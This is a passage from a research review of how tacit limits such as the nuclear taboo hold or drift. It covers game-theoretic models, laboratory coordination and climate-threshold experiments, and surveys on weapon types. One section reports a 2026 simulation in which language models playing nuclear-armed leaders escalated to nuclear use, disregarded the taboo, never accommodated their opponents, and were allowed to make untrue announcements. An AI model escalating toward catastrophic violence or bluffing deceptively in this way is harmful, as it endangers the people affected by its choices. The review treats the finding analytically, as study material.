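With twenty levels and errors of up to two levels, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, and with a hundred levels and errors of up to ten, it narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52. The range depends on the size of the error in levels, not on the number of levels. If inspectors can always tell ten missiles from eleven, a numerical limit on missiles can work as well as a difference in kind, however long the scale. If their counts may be off by one, the range is again 0.33 to 0.67. This suggests that governments will find it easier to enforce limits on large objects that inspectors can count than on quantities they must estimate.

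### A measurement that everyone sees

A common signal removes each party's doubt about what the others have seen. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that France and the United States could enforce a numerical limit on civilian deaths if they committed to meeting at the United Nations and reviewing all the estimates together. They also imagine a custom among Harvard students of wearing flip-flops only when the large public thermometer over Harvard Square shows 95 degrees or more.

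The shared measurement doesn't have to be accurate. If the thermometer always read three degrees too high, the students would still change their shoes on the same days as each other. The witnesses have difficulty because their two readings differ, not because either reading is inaccurate. So one published estimate that is wrong by 1,000 deaths can support a threshold that two secret estimates, each accurate to within 10, cannot.

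In this model, the parties need a shared measurement more than they need a conversation, and a public thermometer provides one without any communication. The tacit-only reading, on which parties who cannot communicate fully need a difference in kind, therefore needs some adjustment. Two governments could also talk for months and still fail to enforce a numerical limit if each suspected the other of withholding its best intelligence. The joint review works only if both can credibly commit to disclosing what they know. The same issue would arise with any numerical AI limit between states.

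When everyone sees the same reading, many thresholds are possible, and the model does not determine which one people will choose. A round number can help them choose because it is conspicuous. Students who have never discussed the matter, for example, are more likely to expect each other to change shoes at 95 degrees than at 93.7. But without a shared or exact measurement, a round number may not be enough to sustain a limit.

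Parties may also have some choice about what they measure. In *Coordination and Continuous Choice*, Morris and Yang (2016) analysed a coordination game in which players decide what information to acquire before they act. If similar situations are sufficiently harder to tell apart than very different ones, the game has a single equilibrium (one stable combination of strategies). Otherwise it has several. This suggests that inspectors might do better to concentrate on checking whether a party has crossed the limit. A test that reliably separates ten missiles from eleven could support a limit of ten that a rough estimate of the whole arsenal would not.

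### Drift when penalties are smooth

The witnesses in the basic model either punish or abstain, but social pressure often varies in strength. People may mildly disapprove of a small departure from what others do and respond to a large one with hostility. Researchers have widely assumed that such pressure can sustain almost any behaviour once it is common. Earlier models supported this assumption, but they allowed only a few distinct behaviours.

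Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023), in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, modelled behaviour and social payoffs that both vary continuously. They found that pressure to conform does not then create several stable outcomes. Other influences, such as the environment, personal preferences and moral beliefs, determine where a population ends up, even if they are weak. Without them, populations linked by migration converge on the same norm. Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, also concluded that weak but steady preferences can determine the outcome when people influence one another.

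A simplified example shows the effect of the smoothness assumption. Models of conformity often make the penalty proportional to the square of the distance from the average, as a model of restaurant tipping in *Modelling social norms* does. Suppose everyone tips 15 per cent, the penalty equals the square of the distance in percentage points, and each point saved is worth 0.2 to the customer. The best choice is to tip 14.9 per cent, which brings a gain worth 0.02 for a disapproval penalty of only 0.01. When everyone does this, the average falls to 14.9, and the best choice becomes 14.8. After fifty rounds the customary tip is 10 per cent, although nobody has tipped more than a tenth of a point below the current average.

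Suppose instead that the penalty is one unit for every point of distance from the average, and proportionally less for a fraction of a point. Tipping 14.9 per cent still saves 0.02 but now brings a penalty of 0.1, so nobody departs from the custom. The custom would be just as stable at 12 or 18 per cent. A squared penalty is tiny for small departures from the average, and a series of these adds up to a large one, as in salami tactics, except that nobody has to plan it.

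What people compare themselves with also matters. If customers judged their tips against a fixed 15 per cent instead of the current average, they would drop to 14.9 per cent and stay there, even with the squared penalty. A written limit can supply a fixed reference like this, while a limit based only on what everyone currently does shifts with their behaviour.

Attachment to tradition might have a similar effect. *A norm about harvest division* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the Derung people of southern China, who divide their harvest by a customary rule. The Derung dislike the rule and do not expect sanctions for breaking it, but they follow it anyway, mainly because they want to keep to tradition. This is consistent with the 2023 model, in which preferences can hold a norm in place where social pressure alone cannot.

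The tipping example assumes that people conform to an average, which may be unrealistic. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, found that a model in which people prefer clusters of common choices fits data on human decisions better under many conditions. Tips probably cluster at 15 per cent rather than 14.9, so this kind of conformity might slow the drift away from round numbers. This is a conjecture, however, and in their simulations such conformity often moved populations towards the extremes faster.

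A numerical limit can therefore drift if the penalty for exceeding it grows smoothly from zero. An abrupt penalty at the limit prevents the drift, but enforcers who can't see each other's measurements will doubt each other in close cases. They can apply such a penalty with confidence only if they can count exactly, see the same measurement or act without each other's help.

### Models in which points on a scale last

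Some models are more favourable to limits on a scale. In *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (2023), Anagnou, Polani and Salge simulated groups that began with 100 agents sharing a supply of food. Each agent could see how much the previous ten had taken and fined any that had taken more than it considered acceptable. Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, passing on their appetites and standards with occasional changes.

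Without noise, average consumption settled after about 200 rounds, at levels that differed from one run to the next. The groups had arrived at a somewhat arbitrary point on a scale and kept to it. When Anagnou and colleagues added random variation to the agents' behaviour, the averages kept shifting and many groups fell into continual punishment. The noisy groups typically shrank to about 20 members, while the others grew into the thousands. (The team later found a programming error but reported that nearly all the results held after they had corrected it.)

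This result is consistent with the unravelling model, because the agents punish independently and don't need others to join them. It is also consistent with the tipping example, because the penalty is abrupt. An agent imposes the same fine for a tiny excess as for a huge one.

A finer scale can even reduce disagreement. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* models people who use reputations to decide whether to help others. Observers disagree far less when they keep graded scores instead of labelling people good or bad, because one mistaken observation can turn a good label into a bad one but moves a score only slightly. This advantage depends on a long record of conduct in which errors can average out, so it would help less with a limit that governments have to enforce after a single breach.

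Some real customs have also settled between the extremes. Norms such as duelling and footbinding lasted a long time and were rarely all-or-nothing, as Jindani and Young (2023) point out in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, which develops a theory that allows for intermediate forms. Such customs count against the idea that social pressure can support only complete bans or complete freedom. They are weaker evidence for numerical limits, because a custom with several recognised forms differs from one that can take any value on a scale.

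### Two rivals or a group of enforcers

The unravelling model fits several governments deciding whether to punish someone else, and adding more governments does not remove the problem. In a version with ten witnesses, a witness whose reading is exactly at the threshold thinks that any number of the other nine, from zero to nine, is equally likely to punish. The models of conformity and reputation also describe groups, in which one member usually has little effect on the rest.

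Two rival states differ in that each enforces the limit by changing its own behaviour. The standard theory for this situation is about games that the same players repeat. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1986 result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, one of the so-called folk theorems. Roughly, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each player better off than the worst outcome the others could force on it.

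Suppose two states have each agreed to keep no more than ten missiles. Building an eleventh brings an advantage worth 1 this year, but the other state then abandons the limit, and the violator loses 0.2 in every later year. If a state values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, its future losses are worth 0.2δ/(1 – δ), which outweighs the advantage if δ is above five-sixths. The same calculation works for a limit of eleven missiles or 137, provided the gains and losses are similar.

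The strict reading is therefore logically wrong for two patient states that can see each other's actions. The folk theorem does not show how they would settle on a limit of ten rather than 137, which is the problem Schelling's account of focal points addresses.

The unravelling argument does not carry over directly to two rivals, because neither has to guess whether a fellow enforcer will join in. Measurement errors still cause trouble, mainly through false alarms. If one state has exactly ten missiles and its rival counts eleven, the rival will respond to a breach that never happened, and the first state will see that response as unprovoked. The rival could ignore counts of eleven, but then the first state could add a real eleventh missile at less risk. In their review of earlier work, Anagnou and colleagues report that cooperation is generally less stable when it can vary by degrees. They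 also cite a study in which generous strategies did better in noisy conditions because they avoided rounds of mutual recrimination.

The unravelling model could apply to two rivals if both were privately judging the same event. For instance, each might separately estimate how serious a border clash had been, and want to abandon restraint only if the other was about to. A numerical tripwire for general war would then have the same weakness as the threshold of 10,000 deaths.

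A proportional response may avoid some of these difficulties. Hoffman and colleagues also considered witnesses who can choose how severely to punish and who want to match each other's severity. A sharp threshold still fails, but a punishment that rises linearly with the harm can be stable, because small differences in how the witnesses read the harm lead to only small differences in their responses. Churchill's promise to build two battleships for every one that Germany added worked similarly. If British intelligence had counted one German ship too many, Britain would have built two unnecessary battleships, but the rule would not have required it to abandon all restraint.

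## Laboratory games of coordination and of dangerous thresholds

Models of limits rest on assumptions about how people react when they are unsure of each other. Experimenters can check some of these assumptions by paying people to play simple games and recording their choices. In coordination games, players win by making the same choice without talking. In threshold games, a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a danger point, which represents a natural discontinuity.

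### Matching a partner's choice

Schelling's own trials with maps and numbers were small and informal. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied the same kind of game in *The Nature of Salience* and developed a method that researchers still use, in which people pick any option they like and then guess what somebody else picked. The picks show what comes to mind first, and the guesses show what people expect to come to other people's minds. Players who are trying to match may instead look for a rule that would work if both followed it, such as taking the odd one out.

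Two people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 would match once in a hundred attempts if they chose at random. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. All three numbers are conspicuous, so two players can still choose different ones. If a third of the players chose each number, two players would fail to match two times in three.

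In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) come closest to testing categories against prominence. They gave students in San Diego sets of three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city, so the city was different in kind. Both members of a pair were paid $5 if they chose the same card. The students shuffled their cards first so that nobody could use the order as a clue. Between 58 and 89 students played each version.

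| Cards | Share choosing the city | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 58% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% |

Most players took the city when the two presidents were obscure, but when the presidents were famous, players matched no more often than if they had drawn cards at random. They had noticed that the city was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid other students to agree on which card was unlike the rest, between 80 and 94 per cent chose the city. If the players with Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin had also tried to pick the card unlike the rest, about 65 per cent of pairs would have matched instead of 34 per cent.

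Gneezy and Rottenstreich favour the explanation that famous names change how people think about the problem. Many players would otherwise look for a rule that would serve both players, but with famous names they try to predict which name will appeal to the other person, and Lincoln and Washington appeal about equally.

These players often didn't use a difference in kind that they could see, which counts against the tacit-only reading. But the result gives only limited support to the conspicuousness reading, because two equally famous presidents cannot guide players to a single choice. A better test would include one famous option, several obscure ones and an odd one out.

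Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden came closer to this in 2010 with lists of European cities. English participants saw Berlin, Paris, Prague, Rome and Calais, the only one that isn't a capital. Of those trying to match, 61 per cent chose Paris, the most prominent to them, rather than Calais. Dutch participants saw Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim, again the only one that isn't a capital. Only 17 per cent guessed that another person would pick Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when they were trying to match. The lists differed, so the contrast between the two countries is only suggestive. But each group did fairly well by its own method, and an English player paired with a Dutch one might have done badly.

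None of these experiments lets people choose between a difference in kind and a point on a scale. Presidents and cities don't form a scale, and the number games contain no break between categories. No experiment seems to have made that comparison yet. Researchers could ask pairs of people to try to choose the same upper limit on the size of a weapon, from 1 to 100, after telling them that the weapon's design changes at 37. The tacit-only reading would gain support if most people chose 37, and the conspicuousness reading would if most chose 50.

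### When the players prefer different outcomes

Rivals looking for a limit usually care more about where it falls than two people choosing a card care about which card they pick. Schelling expected the need to agree to override such preferences, as when the parachutist who lands far from the bridge accepts the longer walk. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this. Players usually matched by choosing a well-known label when both earned the same amount wherever they met, but when the payoffs differed even very slightly, the label lost much of its effect and many pairs failed to match.

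The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* describes a game in which participants imagined playing with a student at the University of Chicago, and each player had to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers. Suppose, for illustration, that meeting at the more famous building pays one player $100 and the other $101, and that meeting at the other building reverses the two amounts. The extra dollar is trivial beside the $100 that both lose if they choose different buildings, but it gives them something besides fame to consider. A player who expects the other to go after the extra dollar will choose the building the other prefers. If both reason this way, they choose different buildings, as they also do if both go after the dollar.

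Crawford and colleagues found that the failures varied with the size of the payoff difference in complex ways. They thought the pattern fitted "level-*k*" reasoning, in which each player starts from a guess about how an unreflective person would choose and then thinks a few steps ahead. On this account, each player responds to an imagined opponent who may not resemble the real one, so the players do not share the single expectation that Schelling's theory requires.

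Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) call games with this mixture of common and opposed interests tacit bargaining games. The simplest is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. These games can also serve as simplified models of bargaining between people who can talk.

In 2013 the same team used a richer version, in which two players see a board with valuable discs on it and a home position for each player. Each player decides separately which discs to claim, and both lose out if their claims overlap. A disc is worth the same wherever it lies, so its distance from a player's home should not matter. But distance suggests the rule that each player takes the discs nearer their own home. Experiments of this kind, like those with the skyscraper game, have shown that such cues help much less when the players prefer different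 outcomes than when their interests coincide.

These findings weaken Schelling's inference from games of pure coordination to bargaining between enemies. But the laboratory stakes were small, and two governments that fear a nuclear war might set aside their preferences more readily than students who might lose a few dollars. Laboratory experiments cannot settle this, because researchers cannot offer players stakes that large.

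### Language models as players

Two studies published in 2026 replaced people with large language models. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, mainly on the city lists and similar questions that Bardsley and colleagues had given to about 50 people in each country. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

The models gave more uniform answers than people when they simply picked an option, but this advantage shrank when the task was to match. They did about as well as people on the Dutch questions and clearly worse on the English ones, where they favoured options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of clues. More reasoning did not help. One model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in the list, which does not help with matching because the order was random and the partner may see a different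 one. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or higher.

Aharon and colleagues also report that the models consistently failed on questions that needed common sense about numbers. If so, a figure that stands out to people may not stand out to an AI system that has to recognise the same limit. Differences in training could lead models to disagree with each other, or with the people they deal with, about what is obvious, as different generations of Schelling's students did.

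In this version of the bargaining table game, a disc paid its value only if both players assigned it to the same person. If they disagreed, both were fined 20 per cent of its value. One of the larger models did about as well as a strategy of giving each disc to the nearer player. The human choices came from 93 university students.

The other study bears directly on Schelling's favourite limit. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose an action before seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear attack. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but the announcement did not have to be true.

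The list was adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn, but the models saw only verbal descriptions, with no numbers or rankings. They could therefore have treated the first nuclear option as different in kind from everything below it. Payne reports that the nuclear taboo did not impede escalation, so in this respect first use was more like another step than a break. The models rarely chose all-out nuclear attack. They may have recognised a break between limited nuclear use and an all-out attack, or they may have avoided the most extreme option simply because it was extreme.

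The circumstances of the game affected restraint. One model was passive when a crisis had no time limit but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence. An action also had a small random chance of turning into a more violent one, and only the player responsible knew it was an accident, which made restraint harder to recognize.

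These results are weak evidence about whether the taboo restrains human leaders. Every crisis ended with a winner, and 18 of the 21 ended in a knockout, so the game gave the players less reason to value a shared limit than Schelling thought real enemies had. The models also had nobody to protect and no future after the last turn. Payne does show that a system can learn from a vast amount of human writing, presumably including a good deal about the nuclear taboo, and still fail to act on it. Schelling thought that a limit's authority comes from expectations. A government that let such a system choose its moves could no longer rely on the other side's expectations about how people behave.

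### A danger point that everyone knows

In the threshold games, the line has consequences whether or not the players find it obvious. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. They were studying climate tipping points but did not mention the climate to the players.

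Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, all out of an allowance of €11. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, including the one who gave it. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. (A separate fund of €20 ensured that nobody went home in debt.)

Without the €15 penalty, this would be a standard prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by giving nothing, even though all would be better off if everyone gave. Giving even a cheap chip costs a player €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to that player, while the group as a whole receives €0.50.

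With the penalty, nobody has a reason to cheat if the others can be relied on. If everyone gives 15 chips, each player spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends with €12.50 of the working money. A player who then holds back one chip saves €1 but loses €15, because the group falls one chip short. It is also a stable outcome for everyone to give nothing and end €4 down, because a single player's chips are wasted if nobody else gives any. The players only have to make sure they all aim for the same one of these two outcomes, since they no longer have to overcome a temptation.

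Before contributing, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group total and a non-binding pledge of their own, and everyone saw these figures. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had contributed much less than they pledged.

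When the threshold was uncertain, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely, nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other reduced its risk only to 93 per cent. When both the threshold and the size of the loss were uncertain, three of the ten groups reduced their risk, the best of them to 80 per cent. In all, Barrett and Dannenberg found that 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold succeeded, compared with none of the 20 that did not.

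### The predicted dividing line

Uncertainty has this effect because each chip then only reduces the chance of the loss, whereas the chip that reaches a known threshold prevents the loss entirely. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of the €15 loss by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the player who gives it. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. Giving it makes sense for the individual only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so *w* can be at most about 15.8.

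If the range is wider, the group still does best by contributing enough to be safe, because all ten players share the benefit of a lower risk. But each player gains by giving one chip fewer, whatever the others do. The same thing happened in the tipping example, where a smooth penalty made each small departure worthwhile.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges. The experiment had 500 participants, with ten groups for each version, including the groups from the earlier study that faced an exact threshold or the widest range. The average threshold was 150 in every version.

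| Threshold | Value to a player of one more chip | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Average group total | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15 if it completes the 150 | 98% | 151 | 8 safe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 80% | 154 | 4 safe, 6 with a 30–80% chance of safety |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 55% | 117 | None safe |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 46% | 113 | None safe |
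| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 18% | 77 | 1 with a 7% chance of safety |

Up to the second version, every group with an uncertain threshold had at least some chance of avoiding the loss, but in the third, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group was certain to lose.

Some of that contrast comes from how the game scores success. One group facing a threshold of 140 to 160 contributed 139 chips, one short of the number needed to start reducing the risk. Average contributions beyond the dividing line were far above the zero that the theory predicts for selfish players, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap. Trust declined gradually across the five versions, as the column on pledges shows. The theory predicted well which groups would escape but was less accurate about how much people would give.

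The range from 145 to 155 also provides evidence on conspicuous numbers. With an exact threshold of 150, each player's fair share was obviously 15, and 56 per cent of players gave exactly that. Complete safety at 155 would require 15.5 chips each, which the rules did not allow, so some players had to give more than others. Almost half of them proposed 160 instead, or 16 each. The players were drawn to an equal share even when it took more chips than safety required. Yet the groups still averaged 154 chips, so cooperation did not collapse when the total needed for safety could not be divided equally.

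These games count against the strict reading, since most groups that knew the threshold kept to a number. They are a poor test of the tacit-only reading because the players exchanged proposals and pledges before acting. The groups on the wrong side of the dividing line still failed despite this communication. They proposed ambitious targets, and many players said afterwards that they had used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to give.

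Earlier experiments found less dramatic effects. Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve, most with groups of five and none with communication. Uncertainty usually reduced cooperation in them only when the uncertainty was very large. In eight of the experiments, players drew on a common stock, like the fish in a fishery. Each player asked for as much as they liked, and nobody got anything if the total exceeded the stock. When the size of the stock became more uncertain, players tended to overestimate it, ask for more and expect others to ask for more too. Rivals who don't know where a danger lies might similarly overestimate how far they can go before reaching it.

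### Warnings that come partway through

Uncertainty about a danger point may shrink as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied whether a warning could restore cooperation in a group that had started playing without a warning. Their 240 participants, from the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six. Each began with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of what they had left.

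Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, half of the group's money. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

Ninety per cent of groups contributed at least $120 when the threshold was known, compared with 30 per cent when it was uncertain. The figure was 40 per cent after the vaguer warning and 70 per cent after the more precise one. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent was not statistically significant. The evidence was firmer that the more precise warning made people give more in the second half of the game.

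Even then, most groups contributed too little to be safe. A total of $132, only $22 from each player, would have removed all risk, but just two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached it. The average total was $124, which leaves about one chance in three of disaster when the threshold lies between $108 and $132.

A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested this with 750 people recruited online, in groups of five, with 25 groups playing each version of the game. The rules were similar, with 40 tokens for each player. Groups that would receive a warning began with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. To stay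 safe, they had to contribute more than they had planned.

Both warnings raised contributions sharply, but only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens after the vaguer one and 36 per cent after the more precise one. Among groups that had faced a threshold between 100 and 200 from the beginning, 28 per cent reached 150, so the warnings produced no reliable improvement. Timing was part of the difficulty, because a group that had contributed about 60 tokens by the halfway point, as the theory predicted, needed another 90 of the 100 that the rules still allowed to reach 150.

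The warnings did help groups pass the old expected threshold of 100 tokens. Every group given the precise warning passed it, compared with 80 per cent of groups that faced the original range throughout, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Hurlstone and colleagues also found that knowing the threshold isn't always enough. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent reached a known threshold of 150. This may be because a known danger point restrains people less when avoiding it costs them nearly as much as crossing it. At a threshold of 150, a player who gives a fair share of 30 tokens keeps 10 if the group succeeds, while one who gives nothing to a group that fails still keeps four. At a threshold of 100, the corresponding figures are 20 and four.

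Uncertainty did not always reduce cooperation much. Groups facing a threshold between 50 and 150 gave about as much on average as groups that knew it was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold at all. The effect of the range's width depends on the size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it, so the figures of 15.8 chips and 10 per cent uncertainty cannot be applied to other problems, including AI, even if AI has a danger point that someone can locate.

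### From finding a line to holding one

Coordination games, like Schelling's prize test, show that people can find a line more often than by chance, and that even small conflicts of interest make this harder. The games end once the players have matched, so they cannot test whether a line will last.

The ten-round threshold games come a little closer to testing whether a line can last. Hurlstone and colleagues found that contributions stayed fairly steady over the ten rounds when the threshold was certain and declined when it was uncertain. But after every round, all the players saw exactly what everyone else had contributed. Rivals often lack such a common signal, as did the two witnesses in the unravelling model.

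The rules of the game also imposed the penalty automatically and on everyone at once, so no player had to decide whether to punish, and none could gain from another's loss. An armed state, by contrast, might risk shared disaster to gain an advantage over its rival, or hide how close it had come to the danger point. Where a limit has no natural danger point behind it, the other side has to impose the penalty by retaliating, and it suffers some harm in doing so.

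Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when a danger point is too uncertain to deter anyone, governments need to create a penalty of their own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to join too.

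## Survey experiments on categories and amounts

Schelling thought people see a first bomb as a decision and an eleventh as more of the same. If he was right, they should react more strongly to a change in the kind of act than to a change in its amount. Survey researchers can test this by describing imaginary acts to many people, varying the details at random and comparing the answers.

### Weapon types with the death toll held fixed

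In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared six kinds of weapon. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. In the scenario, the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships.

Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then chose one from each pair. This produced 20,920 judgements. The strikes varied at random in target, weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people).

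The ratings below come from the statistical model that Allison and colleagues fitted to the answers. They are for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 per cent chance of success.

| Weapon | Kills "some" | Kills "many" | Kills "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Cluster munitions | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
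| Biological | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Respondents disapproved more of a nuclear strike that killed "some" people than of a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount". The largest gap between neighbouring weapons, about half a point on average, separated cluster munitions from chemical weapons. Most countries have banned cluster munitions, but the United States has not, and respondents treated them much like ordinary bombs.

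Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties had the largest effect on support. Respondents thought so too: 71 per cent said the death toll was very important to their choices, and 58 per cent said much the same of the weapon. However, replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval ratings by 0.91 points on average, while raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered them by 0.57. Respondents also gave up effectiveness to avoid nuclear weapons. They chose a non-nuclear strike with a 65 per cent chance of success over a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance in 76 per cent of cases.

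Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain the ranking. About 87 per cent of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional attack, and almost the same share expected one after a chemical attack. But Allison and colleagues did not ask how severe respondents expected the counterattack to be.

The death toll also mattered less when the weapon was nuclear. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.7 points for a conventional strike but by only 0.3 for a nuclear one. That fits Schelling's view that people pay less attention to amounts once someone has crossed a line. The smaller drop may also reflect the rating scale, since approval of a nuclear strike started at 1.8 and could not fall below 1.

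A more serious difficulty is that "some" is vague. Allison and colleagues avoided exact figures partly because governments rarely know them in advance and partly because precise death tolls can numb people. But a respondent may have pictured a dozen deaths from a conventional bomb and several thousand from a nuclear one, and thought of both as "some". In that case, part of the apparent effect of the weapon came from the expected harm.

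Nobody in the scenario had yet used a weapon of mass destruction, so the experiment measured reactions to a first use. Because it did not vary the number or size of the nuclear weapons, it cannot show whether respondents would have minded a second bomb less than the first, or a small one less than a large one.

### Aversion that gives way to usefulness

Earlier surveys found much less resistance. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their answers depended largely on military usefulness. In one scenario, respondents preferred a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda affiliate when it was more likely to work than the conventional alternative.

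Sagan and Valentino later moved President Truman's 1945 choice to a hypothetical war with Iran. Many Americans would support killing millions of civilians in such a war (Parker 2017), and a majority would have accepted two million civilian deaths if they believed this would save 20,000 American soldiers. In survey experiments in the United States and India, described by their author in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country used the weapons.

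Allison and colleagues suggest several reasons why their respondents were more reluctant. Most earlier surveys offered at most one alternative to the nuclear strike, while theirs offered five other kinds of weapon. The nuclear option in their survey was sometimes the less effective one. Their imaginary enemies could also strike back with nuclear weapons, which Iran and al-Qaeda could not.

That last difference matters most for tacit bargaining, because an enemy without nuclear weapons has no nuclear restraint to offer in return. The surveys about Iran and al-Qaeda therefore measured moral aversion more than support for a limit between rivals. Still, *Atomic Aversion* found some concern for reciprocity. The main reason respondents gave for opposing nuclear use was that it would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States.

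Survey results also differ on which weapons people dislike most. A 2023 survey by Smetana and colleagues found that Americans objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, perhaps because they associated chemical weapons with "rogue" states. Allison and colleagues found slightly stronger objections to nuclear weapons.

Schwartz, Chu and Blair (2022) say in *What Americans (Really) Believe About Chemical Weapons* that a significant proportion of Americans privately support using chemical weapons but hide it when researchers ask directly. The study they summarize, *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, attributes the concealment to fear of social sanction.

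This weakens the surveys as evidence of what people feel but does less damage to Schelling's argument. A limit that draws its authority from expectations can survive a good deal of private doubt, as long as people still expect others to condemn a breach. A commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) similarly argues that insincere support can erode a norm but is still better than open rejection. Such support could collapse quickly, however, if people discovered how many others shared their doubts.

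### One victim or ten

Yoeli and colleagues, whose model predicts that people will punish by category when they have to punish together, tested the psychology behind it with stories about offences. They recruited 501 people online in the United States and Canada. Each person read five stories. In every story, either nothing wrong happened or the offence took one of ten sizes. A government executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, for example, or a student stole an item worth between $2 and $20. (One story used a good deed instead, with a man who volunteered at a soup kitchen for one to ten hours a week.)

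Judgements of how morally wrong the executions were jumped by 1.38 units between unfounded rumours and a single death, then stayed flat from one death to ten. Judgements of the theft jumped by 2.28 units at $2 and rose by only 0.03 for each further $2. The amount of community service judged fair for the student did not depend on the item's price.

Size mattered more in a story about an invaded island. When the number of inhabitants rose from 1,000 to 10,000, respondents became more willing to say the country that owned the island should defend it. The increase in willingness over the whole range was about a third as large as the initial jump.

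Yoeli and colleagues also asked what would happen if nobody punished the offence. Respondents thought a government that escaped sanctions would be more likely to kill protesters again, and this expectation was just as strong after one execution as after ten. This supports Schelling's claim that a government concedes something new when it ignores a first breach.

These results don't show that people are indifferent to amounts in general. Each respondent saw only one version of a story, and somebody who reads about five executions can't easily judge whether five is a lot. The ranges were also narrow, and didn't run from one execution to ten thousand, for example. In three studies with 426 adults, Rottman and Young (2019) used the same pairs of words, such as "small" and "large", to describe harmful acts and acts that people consider impure. The amount clearly affected how wrong the harmful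 acts seemed, but it had much less effect for the impure acts. If people think of poison gas and radiation partly as contamination, this might help explain why the death toll mattered less in judgements of chemical and nuclear strikes.

The stories also compare something with nothing. A jump at the first execution therefore fits both the tacit-only and the conspicuousness readings, as does any limit set at zero.

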